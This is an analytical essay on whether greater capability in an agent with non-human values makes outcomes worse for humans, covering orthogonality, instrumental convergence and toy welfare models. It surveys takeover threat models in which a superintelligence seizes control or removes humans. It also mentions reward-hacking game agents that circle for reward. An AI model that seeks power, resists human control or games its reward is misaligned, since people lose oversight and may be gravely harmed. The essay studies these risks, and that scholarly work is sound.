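# Whether a more capable agent with non-human values makes outcomes worse for humans

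## The claim and what it is measured against

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Much of its concern about powerful systems rests on the claims that making an agent more capable harms humans if the agent does not share human values, and that it harms them only then.

The harm claim is that more capability in an agent makes outcomes worse by human standards if the agent's values differ from human values. The only-if claim is that more capability has this effect only if the values differ.

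Neither claim follows from the other, because they concern different agents. The harm claim is about agents with non-human values, which means any ranking of outcomes that differs from the human one, whether it is opposed, unrelated or partly overlapping. The only-if claim is in effect that making agents with human values more capable never makes things worse. To refute the harm claim, a critic needs one agent with different values whose improvement leaves people better off, such as a shipping firm that cares only about profit and gets better at moving grain to a port where people are hungry. Refuting the only-if claim takes an agent that shares human values, such as a well-meaning biologist who gets better at her work and publishes a method that a stranger turns into a weapon. Neither example is evidence against the other claim.

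Let W(c, v) be human welfare when an agent has capability c and values v, and let h be human values. According to the harm claim, W falls as c rises for every v other than h. According to the only-if claim, W does not fall as c rises when v equals h. The two claims are independent unless we also assume that small changes in values make only small changes in welfare. Under that assumption, if extra capability lowers welfare when values are arbitrarily close to h, it cannot raise welfare when they equal h. By the only-if claim, it does not lower welfare there either, so extra capability in an agent with exactly human values would have no effect on human welfare, which is hard to believe. A defender of both claims therefore has to hold either that welfare drops suddenly as soon as values depart from h, or that the harm claim applies only beyond some distance from h.

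### Agents, values and capability

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defines an agent in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as "an entity that perceives and acts". By this definition, people, robots, programs and corporations are all agents. Many agents act on behalf of someone else, their principal, as a lawyer acts for a client. An agent's values are how it ranks outcomes for their own sake. A father who wants money only to pay for his child's treatment values the child's health, not the money. Researchers often write values as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher.

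Capability needs more care. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Reasoning, planning and learning do not appear in the definition. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones a given agent happens to have. They then turn the phrase into a formula:

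Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over all environments μ

The symbol π stands for the agent. An environment is anything the agent can interact with in turns. On each turn the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays a dollar when the agent guesses the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one every time, but a good learner would notice if the coins were biased. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, capped at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter concede that it is a drawback that nobody can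 compute K exactly.

Breadth matters a lot on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, scores very low, below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked, because the crude program can learn a little in almost any environment. Luck does not affect the score. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. On the thirteenth yes, he pulls a gun and shoots the player. Yes was still the intelligent answer given what the player knew, and a less intelligent player who said no would have survived only by luck.

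The definition needs one adjustment to fit the harm claim, because in the formula the goal comes from outside, through the reward. An agent that ignored the reward and pursued a firm goal of its own would score badly even if it were very good at achieving that goal, and the harm claim is about agents of this kind. For both claims, capability therefore means how well an agent achieves its own goals, whatever they are, across many situations. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) summarises a similar definition, which Russell finds in the field since the 1950s, that a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to serve its objectives.

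Capability includes search power and control, and an agent can have one without the other. Search power lets an agent find options that it ranks higher. Control makes the agent's choice, and not someone else's, determine what happens. A chess program that can only advise a human player has plenty of search power but no control over the moves. A timer on a boiler behind a locked door has control while the door stays locked, but almost no search power.

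The definition leaves the goal open, so calling an agent "more capable" does not imply that it is better behaved. This follows from the meaning of the word and does not settle whether real systems can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, as the orthogonality thesis claims.

### From Wiener to Russell

Early predictions of machine takeover did not always mention goals. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. In the quoted lines, Turing bases this expectation only on the machines' capability. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) also considered their goals. He expected machines to design better machines in an "explosion" that could end in utopia or in the extermination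 of the human race, and he thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, gave the idea its best-known form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose ...". He started from checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, then imagined a learning machine that trained on war games and controlled the button in a real war. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice everything else, including national survival, to win on points. Similarly, a factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped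 it six months earlier.

Wiener's warning is about a machine that people cannot interfere with once they have started it, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably. An owner who walked through the bottle factory every evening would lose a day's production at worst. The harm Wiener described therefore requires a loss of human control as well as a wrong purpose, and he doubted that people would keep control as machines improved: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

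Good (1966; sometimes dated 1965) called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote this passage nearly always omit the proviso and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper contains both a warning about the machine and a call to build it.

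The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the idea that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. In a passage from the book quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, Bostrom combines these three ideas and reaches an outcome in which humanity quickly becomes extinct. His reasons are that humans are made of useful atoms and depend on resources that such a system would have its own uses for.

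Russell (2019), writing in the *New York Times*, criticised his own field's "standard model", which has been to build machines that optimise objectives people write down. He argues that if the objective is wrong and the machine is more intelligent than its makers, "we lose". He thinks the flaw went unnoticed for so long because the machines were not especially smart and mostly stayed in the laboratory. His example is the fairly simple learning algorithms of social media, which optimise clicks by manipulating people's preferences and which he calls disastrous for democratic systems. This example suggests that an agent with enough reach can do harm without being more intelligent than people.

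### The argument from competent non-aligned agents

AI Impacts, a research group, has broken this line of thought into premises. Its wiki page, which Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, begins with the assumptions that people will at some point develop superhuman AI and that nobody will take further special action against the risk. Superhuman AI here means systems that match or beat the best human at nearly every task and are far ahead at some. The second assumption is deliberate, because the argument is meant to help people decide whether to act by describing what happens if they do not.

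Premise I is that at least some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour has economic value, training may produce it unintentionally, and a partly goal-directed system may have reason to become more consistent over time. A system counts as goal-directed if it systematically makes some states of the world more probable than others, even if its preferences are as muddled as a human's.

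Premise II is that the outcomes such systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts gives three reasons.

- Nobody has a description of human goals to hand over, and most goals that diverge from them give an agent reason to seek knowledge and power.
- Goals that end badly can be attractive in the meantime. A system with the sole objective of raising a company's revenue might serve the company well for years.
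- Nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful system a particular goal, so even the people who pick a good one may get something else.

Premise III is that if most superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. This could happen quickly if a system designs powerful technologies, perhaps after improving itself, and removes the humans who stand in its way. It could also happen slowly, as AI systems gradually gain power and resources because greater intelligence makes these easier to get.

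From these premises AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI is likely, by default, to bring about a future as bad as extinction.

Premise III is the closest the argument comes to the harm claim, since it links capability to control and control to a worse world. But it covers only systems above a threshold, while the harm claim covers every gain in capability. It also assumes that the system's goals are bad, not merely different from ours as in the harm claim. Premise II supplies the step from "different" to "bad", so a critic can attack the harm claim by arguing either that different goals may be tolerable or that intelligence does not bring control. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes both arguments.

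The premises do not include the only-if claim, and the argument does not need it. Of the writers AI Impacts quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to making it. He sees the danger in AI that successfully steers towards outcomes nobody wants, and sets aside AI that tried to help and made a mistake.

AI Impacts calls the argument suggestive but not watertight. It assigns each premise a substantial probability, which gives the conclusion a probability that is more than negligible. It adds that a great deal depends on how far the goals differ and how much smarter the systems are.

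### Worse by whose values

An outcome can be worse only according to some ranking of outcomes. Both claims use the human ranking, so they are relative to humans. If an AI system fills the world with paperclips because it values paperclips, the outcome is excellent by its own ranking. The harm claim does not imply that the system has made an error, and an agent that values paperclips could make the same claim in reverse, that capable humans are bad for paperclips.

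Human values also differ from person to person, and Grace points out that they would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people who agree about what is good in the present world might, with far more power, choose futures that others would regard as catastrophic. These differences can be ignored where nearly everyone ranks the outcomes the same way, as with extinction. Elsewhere, a claim that an agent has made things worse must specify for whom. An agent that raises a company's profits by polluting a river has made things better for its principal and worse for the town downstream.

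### Worse than what

A ranking does not specify the baseline an outcome is compared with. The baseline could be the same agent with less capability, no agent at all, or the best outcome anyone could have attained.

Suppose human welfare is 100 without an agent, 120 with a weak version of the agent, and 110 with a stronger version. Suppose also that it could have reached 150, say if the stronger version had been given better goals.

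| Baseline | Welfare at the baseline | The stronger agent, at 110, is |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent with less capability | 120 | 10 worse |
| No agent | 100 | 10 better |
| The best attainable outcome | 150 | 40 worse |

The harm claim is about *more* capability, so read literally, its baseline is the weaker agent, and the fall from 120 to 110 confirms it. People are still better off than they were with no agent. That matters to someone deciding whether to have the agent at all, but it does not show whether the extra capability made outcomes worse. A shortfall against 150 does not establish the harm claim either. If the stronger version had produced 130, the extra capability would have helped, even though people would still have missed 20 that they could have had.

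The example also shows that the claim must specify a range of capability. An agent with no capability would leave welfare at 100, so as capability grows, welfare rises from 100 to 120 and then falls to 110. The harm claim is therefore false for this agent if it is meant to cover every gain in capability. Russell and AI Impacts have in mind the upper end of the range, where the system is more capable than the people around it.

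People who defend the harm claim tend to compare a strong agent with a weaker one, or to compare the outcome with the best one attainable. Russell compares today's machines with earlier ones whose weakness hid the problem. Paul Christiano, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, pictures the future as a compromise between paperclips and human flourishing that gets less favourable to humans when the AI systems are a lot more competent. The comparison with the best attainable outcome appears in arguments about lost potential. Grace describes that worry, without endorsing it, as the thought that a future set by one's own values might be vastly better than one set by anybody else's.

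Sceptics more often compare the outcome with what would happen without the agent. Grace, who regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern but far from a certainty, argues that some divergence in values is probably fine because the result is "not worse than what you should otherwise expect without AI". She argues similarly that corporations' goals are clearly not aligned with human goals, yet many people are broadly glad that corporations exist. Good's opening sentence is an extreme case of this comparison. If humanity will not survive without the machine, the outcome without it has a value close to zero, and even a rather poor machine would be better.

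The choice of baseline hardly matters when the outcome is extremely bad. In Grace's version of the argument, the outcomes that superhuman systems want are about as bad as an empty universe, which is worse than any of the three baselines unless humanity was doomed anyway. The choice matters most for outcomes in the middle. At 110, the stronger agent is a gain by Grace's comparison and a loss by Christiano's, even if the two agree on all the facts.

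## Intelligence in general and intelligence with different values

A common answer to the harm claim is that intelligence has done the world a great deal of good. The objection to this answer is that people could benefit from more intelligence in general and still be worse off when an agent with non-human values becomes more intelligent. Similarly, a doctor who knows only that penicillin is good for patients in general may kill a patient who is allergic to it.

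### What each side compares

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, asks in *The World Needs More Intelligence*, a letter to the company's readers, whether we are better off with more intelligence in the world or with less. He thinks the answer should guide how people approach AI. He argues that over many centuries civilisation has advanced largely because people became smarter and better educated. Good doctors and tutors are expensive because raising and training a human being costs so much, and AI could make similar help cheap for everyone. Ng accepts that people can use intelligence for bad purposes, but he expects society to be much better off with more of it.

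All of Ng's historical evidence comes from humans, so it shows what happens when capability rises among agents whose values largely overlap. A doctor and her patient disagree about some things, such as her fee, but both dislike pain and want the patient to live, so he usually benefits when she learns more medicine. Ng's definition of intelligence also makes this evidence seem more applicable to AI than it is. He defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make "good decisions", which could mean decisions that serve the agent's own goals or decisions that are good for everybody. A swindler who gets better at swindling makes good decisions only in the first sense.

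Pessimists usually cite what humans did to other species. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an article in *New Scientist*, an AI researcher argues that humans' cognitive abilities let them outcompete other species for resources, which drove many extinct, and that AI could do something similar to us. Russell calls the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy over much more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem". AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes him and sets out the argument that humans control the world, including which other species survive, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. Under this argument, AI will be a new "species" with better abilities, so it will take control away from humans, and little of what makes the future valuable will remain.

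These steps leave out what the new species wants. Greater capability might be enough for an AI to take control from humans, but the future loses its value only if the AI uses that control for something humans do not want. Some versions of the argument include this condition. Richard Ngo, whom AI Impacts also quotes, says that humanity might become only the second most powerful species if AI systems "don't want to obey us". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts intelligence first and values second in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He describes creating agents much more intelligent than us as "playing with fire", especially because agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans. He may mean that creating such agents is a gamble because nobody can be sure of their objectives in advance.

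The table below sorts the examples by the agent's capability and by whether it shares the values of those affected, who are patients in the medical cases and gorillas in the rest.

| | Values largely shared | Values different |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower capability** | An untrained healer with a patient; gorillas in a forest of their own | Humans with spears in the gorillas' forest |
| **Higher capability** | A trained doctor with a patient; a vet with a sick gorilla | Humans with guns and ploughs in the gorillas' forest |

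Ng's argument compares an untrained healer with a trained doctor, so capability rises while values stay much the same. The species argument compares gorillas who have a forest to themselves with gorillas whose forest humans want for farmland. Capability and values both change in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from each. Neither comparison tests the harm claim, which is about agents whose values differ from humans' both before and after they become more capable.

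The history of other species does contain a comparison like that, though pessimists seldom use it. Humans with spears cared little about gorillas, and many humans with guns and ploughs cared about as little but could do far more damage. The vet has the same human brain and modern tools as a poacher, yet the gorilla is better off for meeting her. This suggests that the harm came from the combination of high capability and different values, as the harm claim predicts. But this is the record of only one species, and humans' values did not stay perfectly fixed, since people with modern technology also set up nature reserves.

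AI Impacts gives several counterarguments. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths or beetles, but it is not clear that they dominate either. This is direct evidence against the claim that a more intelligent agent with different values always harms others, because elephants and beetles presumably want different things and the beetles seem no worse off. "Cognitive abilities" is also a vague term, since a calculator is far better than any human at sums but does not dominate anyone. And humans may dominate other species because they communicate and store information through culture and artifacts, not because individual humans are clever. That would weaken the analogy to AI if AI systems lacked anything similar, but software is easy to copy and share.

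AI Impacts adds that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. These cases show that a large difference in power does not always end in extinction. But the colonisers and the colonised were all human, so the cases are weaker evidence about agents whose values are further from ours.

Two agents that share a goal can still have different values in the sense that matters for the harm claim. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it. His example was dominance over the planet. The two species have different values because each prefers its own dominance to the other's.

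### A worked average

The numbers in this section are invented, as an illustration. Suppose there are 100 agents. Ninety share human values, and each adds 1 to human welfare for every unit of capability it has. The other ten do not share human values, and each subtracts 1 per unit. If every agent gains one unit of capability, the total effect is

90 × (+1) + 10 × (−1) = +80, or +0.8 per agent.

On average, then, more capability is good for humans (+0.8), but among the ten agents with different values its effect is −1. An optimist who cites the first figure and a pessimist who cites the second can agree about every agent in this world. The average does not refute the harm claim, which is only about the ten. The harm claim also does not justify opposing a rise in everyone's capability, because the gains from the other ninety agents outweigh the losses.

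This result depends on harm and benefit being the same size. Suppose that an agent with different values does L times as much harm per unit as an agent with human values does good, and that a fraction p of the agents share human values. The average effect of one more unit is then

p − L(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). When L is 1, more than half the agents must share human values. When L is 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the ninety good agents exactly cancel out the ten bad ones. When L is 99, more than 99 in every 100 must share human values. Someone who wants to conclude from the general benefits of intelligence that more capable AI is good therefore needs estimates of p and L for AI systems, and human history provides them only for humans.

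The average also relies on every agent gaining the same amount. If the ninety gain one unit each while the ten gain ten units each, the total is 90 − 100 = −10, even with L at 1. A decision about whether to make one particular system more capable is an extreme case, since all of the gain goes to a single agent. The decision then depends on whether that agent shares human values, or how likely it is to.

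Values can vary among a hundred people but not among a hundred copies of one AI model. In this example, each agent adds 1 to the total if it shares the relevant human values and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. If each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of sharing them, roughly ninety will, and they can try to restrain the rest. If the model has a 90 per cent chance of sharing them, the expected total is +80, the same as for the people, but the actual total will be either +100 or −100.

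Finally, the sum treats each agent's values as fixed, but greater intelligence might change them, and that would affect how much the extra capability is worth. With one unit of capability each, the agents contribute 80 in total. Suppose that moving everyone up to two units also leads five of the ten agents with non-human values to adopt human ones. The total becomes 2 × (95 − 5) = 180, so the extra unit adds 100, instead of the 80 it would add if values stayed fixed. If moving up to two units instead turned twenty of the ninety away from human values, the total would be 2 × (70 − 30) = 80, and the extra capability would add nothing.

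### Three readings of the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence, in the sense of capability, could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

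*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, distinguishes several claims that are all called the orthogonality thesis. The weakest is that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goals is possible. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote one of the two main papers on the subject, states it as "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". The strongest is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, so knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't help predict its goals. Armstrong also writes that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals. In the post's interpretation, this means that few pairings are impossible, but readers can easily take it to mean that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one set of goals as any other.

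Superintelligent paperclip-makers could be possible and still be very rare among the superintelligent systems that people would actually build. Similarly, no rule excludes short players from the NBA, and a man of five foot three once played there, but a stranger who plays professional basketball is probably tall.

The difference matters because people use the claim about correlation to predict disaster. If intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, and only a tiny part of all possible goals are compatible with human survival, then a superintelligence with randomly chosen goals almost certainly won't have compatible ones. But developers do not choose goals at random, and most of them do not want to destroy the world. The post gives other ways in which intelligence and acceptable goals might go together. The easiest route to advanced AI might be to copy human brains, which would bring human motives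 with them. It might also be impossible to model social behaviour well without some sense of social responsibility. The post takes no position on how likely any of this is, but objects that arguments about what is possible cannot settle the question.

It is unclear how many people hold the stronger version. In one poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 respondents said that the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about mere possibility, although a comment may have influenced them. Both samples are tiny. The author guesses that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who know the thesis read it as a claim of independence.

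The claim that a more capable agent with non-human values makes outcomes worse for humans needs only the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which is that capable agents with different values can exist. If they can, we can ask what happens when they become more capable. The weak form does not help us estimate how many AI systems will share human values, because that depends on how intelligence and values are correlated.

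Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that an intelligent agent could want only to make paperclips. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would do research, build factories and keep ourselves fed. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, so it would not have to be stupid. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that such an agent can exist somewhere in the space of possible designs, from a strong form, that it need not be any more complicated or inefficient than its goal requires.

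In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung offers some evidence from existing AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a number called the reward. Within limits, developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become very good at getting it. Some video-game systems have learned to go round in circles forever because that collected more reward than playing the game as intended. Dung infers that skill and goals are independent in systems like these. He notes that the inference may not extend to other training methods, and that nobody knows whether so many different rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. The inference also depends on treating the reward the developers chose as the system's goal, which is correct only in a fairly undemanding sense of "goal".

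### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

The philosophers Müller and Cannon, whose argument Dung discusses, object that "intelligence" has two senses. In the first, it means only skill at reaching a given goal, which is compatible with any goal. Armstrong makes the same point with a chess computer, which would not start feeding the hungry however good it became at chess. In the second, intelligence includes the ability to reconsider whether one's goals are sensible. Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence should have this ability, because humans have it and a superintelligence is supposed to surpass humans in every cognitive domain. It should then see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. They conclude that the orthogonality thesis is false in the sense of "intelligence" that the argument for existential risk relies on.

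Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal does not give an agent a motive to change it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care about what they recommend. If it wants only paperclips, it will judge any proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, and nearly every new goal would result in fewer. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he does not want people to be murdered. A paperclip-maker would likewise refuse to become kind.

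People sometimes change what they ultimately care about, which is a problem for this reply. Dung answers that the right comparison may be with basic drives, such as eating and breathing, which humans do not give up. Hunger strikers are a partial counterexample because they starve for a cause they have thought about, although we could say that they still want food but want something else more. Dung also answers that the process that fixes an AI system's goals may be separate from its reasoning, even if the two are mixed in humans. I think this second answer is better, but whether it holds depends on how people build the system.

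Even if Müller and Cannon are right about the word "intelligence", they have not ruled out the agent that the harm claim describes, because someone who will not call the paperclip-maker intelligent can still call it capable. Yudkowsky points out that an agent that can surround a star with machines to capture its energy has the same power whether or not we call it intelligent.

Peter Railton objects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may have a common root, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If so, a system that develops high general intelligence would normally acquire moral sensitivity along the way, and removing that sensitivity would damage the system's other abilities. Railton claims only that this is likely, not that a superintelligence must be moral, so he can accept the weak form of the orthogonality thesis.

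Sensitivity to ethically relevant facts can serve bad ends, however. A fraudster may notice that a widow is lonely, which is a morally relevant fact, and use it to take her savings. Dung argues that to undermine the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The suggestion about social responsibility in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* is such a claim. It might be true, but philosophical argument alone will not settle it.

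Another objection, which Dung attributes to the mathematician Olle Häggström, comes from metaethics, the study of what morality is and how we know about it. Suppose that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that people can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (a strong form of moral internalism). A superintelligence would then know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent did so for internalism. At most 41 per cent can hold both views, and probably fewer do, since Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

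Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists do not usually deny that a professor of ethics could call cruelty wrong and feel no reluctance to be cruel. They say that such a professor does not sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong, because he lacks the motivation that this judgement involves. They would say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, but describing it this way would not make it less dangerous.

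Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger, makes a bolder argument from moral realism in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). The post uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains unless they fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a fully rational person would see that the day makes no difference, and that a vastly intelligent machine would similarly see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Bentham's Bulldog gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true, and still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 per cent.

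In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality, which is roughly intelligence, means weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions. Substantive rationality, which is closer to wisdom, means caring about what there is good reason to care about. Parfit's character could be perfect at the first and hopeless at the second. Chappell compares belief to a spider's web with many centres, each a fully coherent set of beliefs. He says reasoning takes a thinker towards the nearest centre, which may not be the true one. Bentham's Bulldog answers that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths, as it does in mathematics. They disagree about whether a thinker can be consistent and well informed and still be wrong about what matters. Chappell seems right to me, because mistaken moral views do not seem to contain any contradiction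 that more reasoning would expose.

Even if Bentham's Bulldog is right, goals that are good in this sense may differ from human values. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a machine that discovered the objective moral truth might kill everyone if that were objectively good, and says that we should then be killed. The harm claim judges outcomes by how humans rank them. Most humans would rank their own extinction very low, so a morally perfect machine could still make things much worse by that ranking.

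The obliqueness thesis is the middle position that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that different agents' values do not all become the same. One reason values change is that people state their goals in terms of how they think the world works. A missionary who wants to save souls but comes to believe there are none has to drop the goal or reinterpret it. More intelligent agents revise their beliefs more thoroughly, so they should face this problem more often. They are also better at noticing when they treat similar cases differently, and may adjust their values to be consistent.

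One reply is that the missionary's underlying goal, say to help people, may have stayed the same while his beliefs about how to achieve it changed. Defenders of obliqueness doubt that we can always separate beliefs from values in this way. If they are right, this counts seriously against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because some goals fit more naturally with high intelligence than others. But values that change with intelligence need not become more like ours, so the problem of different values would remain.

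If the obliqueness thesis is true, both claims are also harder to test. The harm claim compares a more capable agent with a less capable one that has the same values, and there may be few such pairs. The only-if claim is about agents that share human values, and an agent might stop sharing them as it becomes more capable. Any resulting harm would be compatible with the only-if claim, because the agent would no longer have human values.

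### What people infer from intelligence

Most people seem to expect more intelligent machines to be kinder. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) report nine preregistered studies, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data. They give a total of 3,895 participants, mainly British, although the samples they list add up to 3,913.

In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated the man or the AI as extremely high or very low in intelligence, and they judged the more intelligent version to be more moral. In another study, 739 people first read about Tom or OmegaAI having very little intelligence or morality, and then about a breakthrough that greatly increased that trait. When Tom or OmegaAI became more intelligent, people rated both as more moral than before, and the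 increase was about 0.9 points larger for the AI on a seven-point scale.

These participants may have meant only that an intelligent agent understands moral rules better. Myers and Everett tested this in two studies, with 353 and 362 people, that defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing the rules and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them. Participants expected greater intelligence to increase both. The effect on competence was larger, but the effect on motivation was still substantial. In the study that described a sudden boost in intelligence, the effect on motivation was stronger for the AI than for the human. In a final study, 365 people directly rated how much a boost in intelligence would change each trait, and again expected both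 to rise.

In the final study, participants expected the boost in intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In other studies, greater intelligence had no effect on how dangerous the AI seemed, or made it seem slightly less dangerous. So people seem to expect a smarter machine to have better motives but also a greater ability to do harm.

Participants in the studies read short descriptions of imaginary agents and reported what they thought, so the studies did not test how they would treat a real system. Some may have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make it behave ethically. More importantly, the studies measure beliefs about machines, so they cannot show whether intelligent machines have good goals. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. They also accept that capability and good behaviour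 may go together in current AI models, which is a separate question about how developers train them. The findings suggest why Ng's general question is so persuasive. People who expect intelligence to bring good motives may not notice that the question leaves motives out.

People may expect more intelligent agents to behave better because they generalise from other people. Among humans, higher IQ is associated with less antisocial behaviour, crime and violence. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence and moral behaviour are completely independent in our species, but it is weaker evidence about values. A clever person with no scruples may have a clean record because she can earn more as a lawyer than by robbing shops, or because she commits crimes without getting caught.

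The correlation also comes from a narrow range of minds. Humans have similar brains and needs, and most grow up among people who reward cooperation. Nobody knows whether the correlation holds for minds without this background, or for minds far more intelligent than any human. Large rockets blow up less often than small ones because their makers spend more on testing them, so this trend doesn't show that an untested rocket a hundred times bigger would be safe.

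The rocket comparison doesn't explain why intelligence and values seem to be connected in humans, because nobody tests clever people more thoroughly than others. Anyone who thinks the two are independent in AI still has to explain this connection. Bostrom's point about social species offers a partial explanation. Humans evolved to live in groups, so they may care about loyalty, fairness and reputation, and a more intelligent human may be better at acting on these concerns. An artificial mind need not have any of them, and greater intelligence would then help it act on whatever else it cares about.

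## How much the values differ

The harm claim applies equally to agents whose values are opposed to human values, unrelated to them, or partly overlapping with them. A general besieging a city wants it to fall while the people inside want it to stand, so his values are opposed to theirs on that matter. A collector who cares only about stamps has values unrelated to most of what her neighbours care about, and she doesn't care whether her town has a hospital. A baker who wants only profit has values that partly overlap with his customers', because both want bread that people will buy, though they disagree about the price.

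If an agent's values are exactly opposed to human values, making it more capable makes outcomes worse for humans almost by definition. The agent ranks outcomes in the reverse of the human order, so any change that is an improvement by its ranking is worse for people. The question is harder to settle for unrelated or partly overlapping values, and a small model helps show what the answer depends on.

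### A model with one number for agreement

The model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything real. Each of n options has one utility for the agent and another for humans, and the agent picks the option with the highest utility for itself. Both utilities follow a standard normal distribution, so the average option is worth 0, about two-thirds of options are worth between −1 and 1, and roughly one in 44 is worth more than 2. The correlation between the two utilities, r, is 1 if the agent ranks options as humans do, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

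If A is an option's utility to the agent and H its utility to humans, then

H = r·A + √(1 − r²)·E,

where E is the part of human utility that has nothing to do with the agent's. E averages 0. The agent chooses on A alone, so its pick is no better or worse than a random option as far as E is concerned. The expected human utility of the pick is therefore r·M(n), where M(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. M(n) is 1.54 for 10 options and 3.24 for 1,000, so a larger n represents more search power.

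The agent also needs control. Suppose that its choice prevails with probability p, and that otherwise the status quo remains, which is worth 2 to humans. A status quo of 2 is better than about 98 per cent of the options. That is a reasonable picture if people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so that most changes would be for the worse. Expected human welfare is then

W = (1 − p)·2 + p·r·M(n) = 2 + p·(r·M(n) − 2).

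The table compares a weak agent, which sees 10 options and prevails one time in ten, with a strong agent, which sees 1,000 options and prevails nine times in ten.

| Correlation r | Weak agent's pick | Strong agent's pick | Welfare with the weak agent | Welfare with the strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.77 | −1.62 | 1.72 | −1.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 1.66 |
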